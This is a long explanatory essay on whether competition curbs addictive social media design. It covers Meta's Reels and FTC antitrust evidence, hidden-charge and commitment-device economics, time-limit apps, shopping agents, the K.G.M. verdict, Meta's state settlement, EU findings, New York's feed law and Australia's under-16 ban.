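To measure the effect of Reels, Meta withheld it from some Instagram users. Users with Reels spent 48 per cent more time on the app and opened it over 10 per cent more often, so each visit lasted roughly a third longer. They were also about 5 per cent less likely to stop using Instagram. The court concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want".

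Longer visits are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they could come from videos that stay interesting or from videos that are just hard to stop watching. The fall in departures is more informative because, in Ichihashi and Kim's model, an addictive feature makes a platform less attractive to join. If Reels were such a feature, it should have driven some people away.

One explanation is that Reels made Instagram better. Ichihashi and Kim show that competition improves quality when a feature makes a service both more valuable to join and more tempting to keep using. Another is that many Instagram users resemble the naive users in Banchio and colleagues' model, who don't mind when a feed becomes more harmful. Meta could help tell these explanations apart by letting people choose in advance whether to have Reels for the following month.

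Competition did bring users one clear benefit, because Meta shows fewer advertisements alongside Reels than elsewhere in its apps. The benefit is probably small, since Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7 per cent more time there. As with in-play betting, competition may have given users better terms, in this case fewer advertisements per minute, while encouraging them to use the product more.

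### Where users go when an app becomes unavailable

The results of Ichihashi and Kim's model depend heavily on whether a more addictive app takes users' time from rival apps or from the rest of their lives. The Meta trial produced several kinds of evidence on this.

The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, tracked how 6,000 people used their phones. He paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and their use fell by about two-thirds. People paid to use Facebook less increased their time on YouTube the most, followed by Instagram and TikTok.

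People already spend a lot of time on YouTube, so List also compared each app's share of the freed time with its usual share of phone time. For the Facebook group, Instagram's share of the freed time was 4 times its usual share of phone time, compared with 2.7 times for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat.

Bans and outages led to similar shifts. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook. Facebook use had not changed in the comparison group, a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same trend before the ban. Time on Instagram rose by 150 per cent in India and by about 25 per cent in the comparison countries. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, time on Instagram rose by 58 or 72 per cent, depending on the measure.

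Platforms can therefore gain a lot of time by taking it from one another, which makes business stealing a realistic motive. But this doesn't show that total attention is fixed. In the digital addiction experiment, only about half of the time people saved by limiting their apps went to other apps on the same phone. A more addictive feed probably takes time from sleep and friends as well as from rivals, so real platforms fall between the extremes of Ichihashi and Kim's model, where the model has no general result on whether competition helps.

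### Toxic posts and requests for friends' posts

Both models assume that a platform can gain attention with features that leave users worse off. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested part of this assumption with a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. People who had these posts hidden for six weeks spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than a control group. Their own posts were also less toxic.

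A platform that removed toxic posts while its rivals kept them would therefore risk losing revenue to those rivals. People also spend less time on a site when it removes content they value, so the drop in use doesn't prove that toxic posts made them worse off. But a separate survey experiment by the same researchers suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity and that people don't always benefit from what they engage with. Users in the Bluesky experiment enjoyed the less toxic feed more, which is consistent with this.

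Facebook users said in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends. In experiments, Facebook showed some people 20 per cent more of these posts and others 20 per cent fewer, and time spent hardly changed in either group. The court took this as a sign that users did not really want more.

Another reading is that users meant what they said, but that showing them more friends' posts doesn't affect how long they stay. Facebook would then have lost or gained little by granting the request, though it might have struggled to find enough of these posts. A company that judges its feed by time spent therefore has no reason to act on the request.

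### The market-power explanation

The economist Fiona Scott Morton and the lawyer David Dinielli attribute addictive design to too little competition. In a 2020 paper making an antitrust case against Facebook, they called addictive content "another reduction in quality that Facebook's market power allows" (quoted in Ichihashi and Kim). A monopolist with a free product can exploit its position by making the product worse, because dissatisfied users have nowhere else to go. If this is right, more competition should make feeds less addictive.

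Both models contain cases that support this view. Competition reduces addictiveness if users have spare attention, but not enough to use every platform fully. Competition also helps when enough users are sophisticated.

Market power alone does not easily explain the history of short video. TikTok had no monopoly when it introduced its feed, and Meta copied the feed because it was losing users' time to a strong rival. But Facebook was ranking posts by predicted engagement before TikTok existed, and weak competition may have made that easier. Nobody can observe how Facebook would have developed if Instagram had remained an independent rival.

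The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a related argument when it sued Meta in 2020, claiming that the company had a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whatever its position when it bought the two companies. Boasberg found that Meta did not hold one, because TikTok and YouTube now compete with it.

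The FTC also argued that Meta had made its apps worse, which for a free product would amount to a price rise. It cited more advertisements, users' falling opinion of the company and fewer posts from friends. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this evidence. It found that the advertisements had become more relevant, that opinions of Meta mostly followed news coverage, and that friends were simply posting less. It did not believe that users would prefer the apps of ten years earlier. It accepted that the apps might still be worse than they would be with more competition, but direct proof is hard to find.

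The legal test for a monopoly is poorly suited to addictive design. For a free app, a court asks whether the owner could profitably make it about 5 per cent worse, or whether too many users would spend their time elsewhere. That works for extra advertisements, which drive people away. But an addictive feature can make an app worse while increasing the time people spend on it, and the test would then miss the harm. So although the ruling is strong evidence that Meta has rivals, it is weak evidence that they protect its users.

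The FTC's case against Meta is now on appeal. In August 2026 Meta responded to the appeal by pointing out how few friends' posts its feeds now contain (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October the FTC urged the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the court not to revive it (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*).

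If the FTC eventually forced Meta to sell Instagram, users could end up better or worse off. A break-up normally means that users lose some of the benefit of having everyone in one place, but Bursztyn and colleagues note that this loss matters less if a large network mainly makes life worse for people outside it. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, separate owners would have to worry more about users dropping either app, but they would also have a new reason to take time from each other. List's experiment suggests that Facebook and Instagram could each take a lot of time from the other.

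## Time limits, paid services and user-chosen feeds: whether restraint can be sold

Firms sell blocking apps, subscriptions and calmer feeds to help people limit their social media use, but none has drawn a large share of users away from Instagram or TikTok. There seems to be demand for a gentler product, since many people say they use social media more than they would like, and some will pay for help cutting down. Research on hidden charges offers one explanation for these firms' limited success.

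### Why informed customers don't reward honesty

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, asked why firms that hide charges don't lose their customers to firms that are open about them. In one of their examples, ink cost about ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life, but only 3 per cent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

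Suppose a hotel room costs 100 to provide. Hotels charge another 40 for extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost them nothing. Half the guests are naive and don't think about the extras until they arrive. A hotel then earns an average of 20 per guest from extras, so competition pushes the advertised price of a room down to 80. Naive guests pay 120 in all. Informed guests avoid the extras, but the inconvenience is as bad for them as paying 10, so their stay effectively costs them 90.

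An honest rival could charge 100, include the extras and warn everyone about the other hotels. But a guest who heeds the warning learns how to get a room for 90, and goes to one of the other hotels. The honest hotel gains no guests, even if the advertising is free. Charging 10 for the extras wouldn't help, because it would then have to charge 90 for the room, and the total would still be 100. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

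The result depends on how many guests are naive.

| Naive guests | Advertised price when hotels hide the charge | Naive guest's total | Informed guest's total | Honest rival's price | Where an informed guest goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 120 | 90 | 100 | Hotel with the hidden charge |
| 25% | 90 | 130 | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 10% | 96 | 136 | 106 | 100 | Honest rival |

If a hotel's extras are priced at 40 and avoiding them is as much trouble as paying 10, hiding the charge survives competition when more than a quarter of guests (10/40) are naive. If avoiding the extras were as bad as paying 30, an honest hotel would win the informed guests unless more than three-quarters of guests were naive.

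In a social media app, the equivalent of the hidden charge would be the hours that people didn't mean to spend. A sophisticated user can combine the free app with a blocker and use a service funded by other people's attention. On this reasoning, good blockers make a rival app designed to take less of people's time less attractive to those most likely to look for one. The comparison isn't exact, because hotel guests recognise the charge when they pay it, while a regular user of an app may no longer see the hours as a loss.

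Naive customers can learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in fees the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms think of new charges.

### Gym members who pay for good intentions

Companies can profit from selling people help with changing their behaviour even if the behaviour doesn't change. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs for up to about four years. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17, compared with $10 on a ten-visit pass. Eight in ten would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average loss over a membership was about $600.

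The most likely reason is that members overestimated how often they would go. They predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.17. At $75 a month, 9.5 visits would cost about $8 each, making the flat fee a bargain, but 4.17 visits cost about $18 each.

Some members may have chosen the flat fee to push themselves to go, since it made each visit free. That would explain their choice of contract, but not their wrong predictions or why they waited an average of 2.3 months after their last visit before cancelling. Members on monthly contracts were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a full year, although they were paying extra for the right to leave each month.

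Competition between gyms did not remove the flat fee. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 clubs around Boston, and 87 offered the monthly contract. A firm that sells screen-time tools by subscription could benefit in the same way from customers who stop using the tool and forget to cancel.

### Limits that users can override at once

TikTok has a tool that prompts users after 60 minutes of use a day. In the company's tests, it reduced average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents reported by Boise State Public Radio (2024). A project manager wrote that the aim was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", not reducing time spent. In February 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's time limits are easy to dismiss.

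A company that sells advertising has a reason to make its time limits weak. But most limits built into phones, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, also let users override them immediately, as Allcott and colleagues point out in their policy brief.

Few people use the built-in tools, partly, according to Allcott and colleagues, because they are deep in the settings menus. In the digital addiction experiment, which guided participants through the choice, 89 per cent of those offered limits set them. So people may want limits even if they don't use the built-in tools. But the 89 per cent figure doesn't show a large unmet demand, because the participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use, and about 42 per cent of them didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

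Limits can even backfire. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set themselves a limit spent longer on the activity than people without one, unless the limit was very low. Those with a limit may have treated it as an allowance to use up. The experimental tasks lasted only minutes, so the effect may not carry over to longer use at home.

### Commitment and flexibility

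People sometimes have a good reason to go over a time limit, and a limit that nobody can override stops them. The user from the first section has a β of one half. An hour online tonight is worth 6 to this user, and the tiredness it causes tomorrow is a harm of 8. On one night in ten, a friend needs to talk and the hour is worth 20. The table gives the total benefit over ten nights, judged in advance.

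| Type of limit | Nine ordinary nights | The night the friend needs to talk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override at once | −18 | 12 | −6 |
| No override | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Override after a short delay | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With an instant override, the user compares 6 now with half of 8 and goes online every night. A strict lock prevents this but also blocks the call. A delay puts the hour slightly into the future, so the user halves both values. The user then compares 3 with 4 on an ordinary night and goes to bed, but compares 10 with 4 when the friend calls and waits out the delay.

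Making people wait to override a time limit works only if temptation fades during the wait. To test this, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned people in their experiment limits that they could override instantly, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. They are still analysing those results and describe the right amount of friction as an open question.

People's choices suggest that demanding restrictions are hard to sustain. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research on a tool called HabitLab, whose users tended to start with such restrictions and drift towards easier ones, while still hoping to go back.

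### Apps that add a short wait

Several companies now sell the delay by itself. The app one sec makes people wait a moment when they open an app of their choice, then offers to close it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen tested this on its users in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023). According to TIME, attempts to open the chosen app fell by 57 per cent over six weeks in a sample of 280 people. These people had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and Grüning is the company's lead scientist, according to its website.

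The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority has since tried the same app on teenagers. Its *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes an experiment with 269 Danes aged 13 to 17, who averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes of social media a day. After two weeks of normal use, the app began to interrupt them in one of three ways, chosen at random. One group had to wait six seconds at every opening. Another had to say how long they planned to stay and got a reminder if they went over. The third had to reflect on their reasons and feelings, but only at every fifth opening.

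Over the next four weeks, use fell by 36 per cent in the waiting group and 31 per cent in the planning group, but hardly changed in the reflection group. The study had no untreated control group, but the reflection group serves much the same purpose, since a fall caused by the season or by being observed should have appeared there too.

The wait reduced use because teenagers in that group opened social media 59 per cent less often, though each visit was 40 per cent longer. Planning reduced use more among teenagers with low self-control (36 per cent) than among those with high self-control (25 per cent).

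When the teenagers gave up a third of their use, their wellbeing, sense of connection, fear of missing out and satisfaction with social media did not change. The lost minutes seem to have been worth little to them, though four weeks may be too short for wellbeing to respond. The design costs almost nothing, so a platform could offer it immediately, but on these figures the platform would lose about a third of its viewing time from anyone who accepted.

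The authority asked these teenagers to install the app, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have bought it. Allcott and colleagues expect adolescents to have little demand for such tools, because they may not yet have settled views on how much social media is good for them. Adults who choose a delay don't always keep it. In a 2024 study, Haliburton, Grüning, Riedel and colleagues followed users of the delay app one sec for an average of 13.4 weeks. They found that people took breaks from it, overused their apps again, and recovered quickly when they switched it back on.

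### Buying the wrong commitment

The market for commitment also depends on people choosing the right contract, and those who most need one may be the worst at choosing. Suppose an app charges 20 to anyone who breaks their limit during the month. A buyer who expects to fail one month in ten expects to lose an average of 2 a month. If they fail every other month, they lose an average of 10, and may be worse off than with no contract. In *When Commitment Fails*, John argues that people often make this kind of mistake.

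Strong sales of a commitment device are poor evidence that it reaches the people it would help. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues report an experiment with 1,248 people in which many took up contracts to go to the gym more often, and the contracts did increase exercise. But mistaken beliefs and noise in how people valued the contracts also affected who took them.

### Pledges that start when enough people join

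Tools for individuals don't free people from a product market trap. The average TikTok user in the campus experiment would have paid $24 for everyone to leave, but a seller could earn that money only by signing up the whole group at once.

Wait Until 8th, an American campaign founded in 2017, does something close to this for parents. They pledge not to give their children a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school year have signed, so no family has to make its child the only one without a phone. Allcott and colleagues report that more than 145,000 families have joined. That is a small fraction of American families with children, and the figure doesn't show how many pledges took effect or whether the children benefited.

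The condition is easier to meet among parents at one school than among strangers on a national platform. Meeting it also costs the organiser very little, which may explain why a volunteer campaign did so before most companies. Some of the campus researchers founded Nomo, a company that is trying to make a business of the same idea.

### Paying to remove advertisements

A platform funded by subscriptions has, in theory, less reason to make its product addictive, but most subscriptions remove the advertisements without changing the feed. YouTube Premium subscribers, for example, get the same kind of personalised recommendations as everyone else. YouTube said in March 2025 that its Premium and Music services had 125 million subscribers, including people on free trials. That is only about one in twenty of its users.

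Meta began selling Facebook and Instagram without advertisements in Europe in November 2023, for €9.99 a month on the web, and cut the price to €5.99 a year later. It did so in response to European privacy and competition rules, not because a rival was winning customers with a similar offer. The subscription has the real benefit of protecting people from targeted advertising, but it isn't a tool for spending less time on the apps. It may even increase that time, since Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent slightly more time there.

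Subscription firms can also want heavy use, because people are more likely to cancel a service they rarely open. An extra hour of streaming costs a video service almost nothing, whereas a gym saves money when members stay at home. Netflix had no advertisements for years but still started the next episode automatically. In an experiment, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that switching this feature off reduced viewing time.

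### Feeds that users choose

Many people want to change what they watch more than how long they watch. When Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, about half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. A third of the changes they wanted were about watching less. About half were about watching different things, such as more educational videos and fewer comedy ones, which a time limit can't provide.

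The researchers then built an app that showed YouTube videos in two modes, one opening on recommendations and the other on a search box. Forty-six people who wanted to change their habits used the app for three weeks, one with each mode alone and one with a switch between them. With the switch, they felt more in control and more satisfied, and their viewing fitted their goals better. They liked being able to find what they had come for before seeing any recommendations. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can sometimes use a restriction well even when they can turn it off at any time. A search box might work better than a time limit here because it removes the distraction before the user gives in to it.

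Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act has required large platforms in the European Union to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. The personalised feed remains the default, and there is little public information on how many people have switched. In October 2025 a Dutch court found that Facebook and Instagram switched users back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app, and ordered Meta to keep their choice.

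A feed without profiling isn't necessarily better. In Meta's 2020 tests of chronological feeds, Andrew Guess and colleagues found that users saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources. Users also seem to have used some of the time they saved on other apps.

Turning off an algorithmic feed may not undo its effects. In a 2023 experiment on X, Germain Gauthier and colleagues moved some users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others the other way. Turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved users' political views to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off. A right to opt out of a preference-shaping product is therefore more useful before people use it than after.

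Bluesky and Mastodon give users more choice than a single setting does. Mastodon is a network of separately run servers with no advertising and a chronological main feed. On Bluesky, outsiders have published tens of thousands of feeds that others can adopt, so someone with a gentler way of ranking posts can compete for users, who keep their accounts and contacts when they switch. This openness made possible the less toxic feed that Bluesky users enjoyed more in the 2024 experiment.

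So far neither Mastodon nor Bluesky has put much pressure on the larger networks. Mastodon's monthly users peaked at about 2.5 million in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and then fell by more than half. Bluesky passed 40 million registered accounts in 2025, but far fewer people use it on a given day. Both networks let people choose their feed, but moving to them means leaving friends behind on another platform, and that loss keeps most people from moving.

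Interoperability would reduce that loss by letting people on different services see and answer one another's posts. Europe's Digital Markets Act requires it of the largest messaging services but not of social networks. The big platforms have resisted outside tools. In 2021 Facebook banned the developer of Unfollow Everything, a browser extension that emptied people's news feeds without removing their friends. The exit condition fails here because the established firm controls access to the product that a rival offering restraint would need to modify.

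### Software that chooses on the user's behalf

A user agent is software that takes a person's request, gets offers from several platforms and ranks them. Meta's Muse, for example, can already research products and buy them with the user's approval. An agent doesn't get bored or tempted, and it can compare more firms than a person would, so it might restore some of the discipline that competition loses when people choose on impulse. Recent research suggests that whether it does depends on what the agent remembers.

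*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market built from Amazon reviews, with language models playing all the parts. Each of six platforms offered one product with an explanation, an agent picked a shortlist of three, and a simulated shopper decided whether to buy. The researchers tracked a product that the real reviewer had bought and liked. It came up in about a fifth of cases when the shopper had to start on one random platform, and in nearly nine-tenths when the agent asked all six. Part of that gap comes from the design, since real shoppers don't pick platforms at random.

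The platforms then competed through their explanations. A third of them made confident, one-sided pitches without inventing facts, and these platforms took 73 to 78 per cent of the top places. When the agent tracked whether each platform's past claims had matched the shopper's experience, the one-sided platforms' share fell to 36 to 41 per cent. The shopper also bought the right product about 6 percentage points more often in that market.

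Increasing the number of platforms from 6 to 24 made the right product 8 percentage points more likely to be offered but 13 points less likely to be bought, because more products competed for the same three places on the shortlist.

A model by the same group helps explain why records matter. In Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, a product has a true value r between 0 and 1, and the platform reports

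A = r + λ(1 − r),

where λ is the degree of exaggeration. A product worth 0.6 with λ at one half appears to be worth 0.8. If the agent keeps no records, one stable outcome is for every platform to claim the maximum of 1. The agent then can't tell the offers apart and picks at random. Suppose the user's old platform offers 0.7 and two new ones offer 0.9 and 0.2. A random choice is worth 0.6 on average, so the user would have done better to stay with the old platform and ignore the competition.

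If the agent has records of how much each platform has exaggerated in the past, it subtracts that amount from the platform's new claims. A platform that always overstates by the same amount then gains nothing by it, so the method doesn't require platforms to be honest. It works less well when platforms keep changing how much they exaggerate.

Learning is also slow, because the agent can check only what the user consumes. Suppose 20 platforms all claim to be worth 1, but the user's old one is worth 0.5, one new one is worth 1 and the other 18 are worth nothing. Over the first ten choices, the user gets at most 0.15 on average. The number of choices needed for a guaranteed gain rises in proportion to the number of platforms. In the researchers' own test with Amazon data, records helped correct exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

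An agent can mislead its user even when it ranks every product correctly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. Suppose a shopper used to choose between a basic product and a premium one worth 100 to them, and bought the premium one for 62 because its quality stood out. An agent now shows them the premium product at 60 and a middling one, worth 80 to them, at 45. These two are closer in quality, so the price difference stands out and the shopper buys the middling product. They gain 35 instead of the 38 they gained before, although the premium product was still their best option and had become cheaper.

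Letting the agent make the final choice avoids this, and here the shopper would gain 40 if prices stayed the same. But in some of the markets Guo and colleagues study, delegation raises prices. Shoppers who underrate quality differences force the makers of better products to charge less, and an agent that values quality fully removes that pressure.

All three studies assume that shoppers' underlying tastes stay the same. A record of past claims is only as reliable as the user's later judgement, which a preference-shaping product can change. If a month on a video app has made someone prefer quick-cut clips, they will report that the app was as good as it promised, and the agent will trust the app more.

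An agent could instead keep to limits its user set beforehand, such as half an hour of video a day and none after eleven. It would then be a commitment device, with the usual trade-off between strictness and flexibility. If the user could change its instructions in a moment of temptation, it would amount to a time limit that can be overridden instantly. The agent would also have to come from a firm that gains nothing when the user stays online, which might rule out firms whose business depends on users growing attached to their agents.

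## Courts, design rules and age limits for social media

Few people have left the big platforms for gentler services, so courts and governments have tried to change the platforms themselves. Lawsuits make harmful designs more expensive, so a firm gives up less profit by avoiding them. Design rules can apply to all rivals at once, which helps when a platform that made its feed less compelling on its own would lose users' time to the others. Age limits and curfews apply to young people, who are less able to foresee how a product will affect them. They could also help groups of friends leave together when each stays because the others do.

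Regulators can count deleted accounts within weeks. Finding out whether children sleep better or feel happier takes repeated surveys and preferably a comparison group, so there is much more evidence of compliance than of benefit.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The woman court papers call K.G.M. was 20 when her case came to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications for her anxiety, depression and distress about her body. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before trial.

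K.G.M.'s lawyers relied heavily on the companies' internal papers. In one from 2018, Instagram staff argued that the company had to bring children in before their teens to win over teenagers. Meta replied that K.G.M.'s troubles came from her home life and that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. YouTube argued that she had watched its short videos for little more than a minute a day.

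In March the jury found that both companies had designed their apps negligently and failed to warn users of the danger. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million for her injuries and another $3 million to punish the companies, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta then appealed, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported in July.

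Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, so its share of the $6 million award equals roughly eleven minutes of revenue. The award alone could not end the companies' free rein to addict children, though one campaigner told Common Dreams that it was over (*'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026).

The number of other users who could win matters more. Suppose a feature earns a platform $5 a year from each of 10,000 teenagers, or $50,000 in all, and seriously harms one of them. If this teenager has a 1 per cent chance of suing and winning $6 million, the feature's expected cost is $60,000 and the firm should drop it. If the chance is half as large, the expected cost is $30,000 and the feature is still profitable. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, but it is hard to prove what caused a depression that developed over years, and many injured users will never sue.

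Lawsuits can also help users foresee a product's effects, because they make internal research public and give companies that fear failure-to-warn claims a reason to warn. But K.G.M. began using these products in primary school, and a warning would have helped her little at that age.

### The dispute over addiction and editorial freedom

Critics object that the case depends on social media addiction, a condition that psychiatrists have not agreed exists. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder but has no equivalent for social media. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that some people's use is a problem but not a clinical addiction.

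Research supports part of this objection. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found that 18 per cent of American Instagram users felt at least somewhat addicted, but only 2 per cent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. In an experiment, prompting people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it. Careless use of the word "addiction" may therefore do some harm by itself.

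The jurors had to decide whether the companies had been negligent and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s injuries. Their verdict did not depend on a diagnosis, because a product can be negligently designed even if the people it hurts have no recognised disorder. The economists' definition of addiction doesn't require a recognised disorder either.

The evidence on causation is weaker. In the largest experiment, people who left Facebook for six weeks felt only slightly better on average. A small average effect could include severe harm to a few users, but it can't show whether a particular person was among them. Jurors had to infer harm from K.G.M.'s history, and another jury might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

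The other criticism is that such verdicts threaten editorial freedom. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected speech when the platform applies its own content standards. Federal law also shields platforms from most claims over what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore had to argue that the design hurt her, whatever the posts contained. Mike Masnick, who edits the news site Techdirt, replied that the distinction between design and content is false, because nobody would get hooked on an endless scroll of videos of paint drying.

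A product's design can affect how much people use it, even though Masnick is right that they come for the content. Nobody would play a slot machine that never paid out, but the speed of the game still affects how much players lose. Switching off Netflix's autoplay and making Danish teenagers wait six seconds both reduced use without changing the content. The Supreme Court expressly left open how it would treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying any standards for content. The case for treating a feed as an editor's work is weaker if the feed simply predicts what will keep someone watching.

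Letting juries decide case by case which features are too engaging is still dangerous. The line is hard to draw, since a gripping television series also keeps people up at night. Meta can survive an expensive mistake about where it falls, but a small network with a calmer feed might not, and it might exclude teenagers or close down to avoid the risk. Liability could then protect the largest platforms from the rivals that users most need.

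### Meta's settlement and its rivals

The trial that opened in Oakland in August 2026 involved far larger sums. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first among 29 states that had sued Meta together. *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted projections of more than $1 trillion in claims.

Meta settled within ten days. The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that the deal resolved claims by 47 states. Reports that also counted territories gave higher totals. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reported that $12 billion is guaranteed, about three weeks of Meta's revenue.

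Under the deal, Meta must limit teenagers' access at night and the time they spend each day, hide like counts by default and show prompts to pause. It must also offer teenagers an opt-in chronological feed. The deal does not restrict infinite scroll. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects the reports to stay confidential. If so, outsiders will struggle to find out whether teenagers sleep more or just move to TikTok.

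Meta will pay about $5 billion of the maximum payment only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent obligations. If they do, Meta will also block teenagers for longer at night and tighten its daily time limit.

A firm might want such a clause because it loses less usage if its rivals make the same change. Suppose a teenager spends an hour a day on Instagram and an hour on TikTok. If only Instagram becomes less addictive, it loses 20 minutes, of which TikTok gains 12 and the teenager gets back 8. If both platforms make the same change, each loses 20 minutes but gains 12 from the other, so each is down only 8 minutes and the teenager gets back 16. The clause also gives the states, which would receive the extra money, a reason to pursue the other companies.

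Settlements have also ended the other test cases. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers due for trial either settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial settled with every company. A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by a 16-year-old and an 18-year-old, reached jury selection in late October. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both teenagers, Meta settled that week, and Snap did on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

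K.G.M.'s case is therefore the only one of these in which a jury has weighed the evidence on addictive design. The $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October concerned privacy and hate speech. The settlements are weak evidence of whether the claims are true, since companies may be settling because they expect to lose or to avoid even a small chance of a huge award.

### European findings and New York's feed law

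A regulator can set the same requirements for every large platform without waiting for injured users to sue. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

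The Commission wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendations. According to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July because it thinks some of their features encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults.

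A preliminary finding does not require the company to change anything. The company can contest the evidence or offer commitments, and only a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that could be about $12 billion, which is comparable to the American settlement.

The Commission has closed one case of this kind. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching and liking videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the whole European Union. TikTok complied quickly and fully, but the scheme was so new that there was little use to reduce, and removing infinite scroll from an established feed would be a much bigger test.

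New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) bars platforms from using data about users under 18 to rank their feeds unless a parent consents. Platforms also need a parent's consent to send these users notifications about feeds ranked this way between midnight and 6 a.m. Without consent, platforms can still answer minors' searches and show them posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. Europe's existing rules let users opt out of profiling, whereas New York makes the unprofiled feed the default for minors.

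In Meta's tests of chronological feeds, users spent some of the time they saved on other apps. A state-wide rule should reduce this shift, because a teenager who left Instagram would find a similar feed on TikTok. The rule would not stop teenagers from moving to games or streaming, and a 15-year-old who passes as an adult would still get the ranked feed.

New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025 and took comments until December. The law takes effect 180 days after she finalises them, so by December 2026 it will have been in force for at most about six months. That is too short to learn much about its effect on teenagers' sleep or mood.

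These laws also raise questions about editorial freedom. In 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the main limits on feeds in a similar California law, but it blocked a rule about hiding like counts. Judges may therefore accept limits on how a platform ranks posts for children but reject other design rules in the same law.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty.

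Platforms in Australia had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by the three-month point, according to Social Media Today. The country has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so this might suggest that hardly any of them still had an account.

The regulator's own survey, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), had very different results. Researchers questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April.

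| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After about three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
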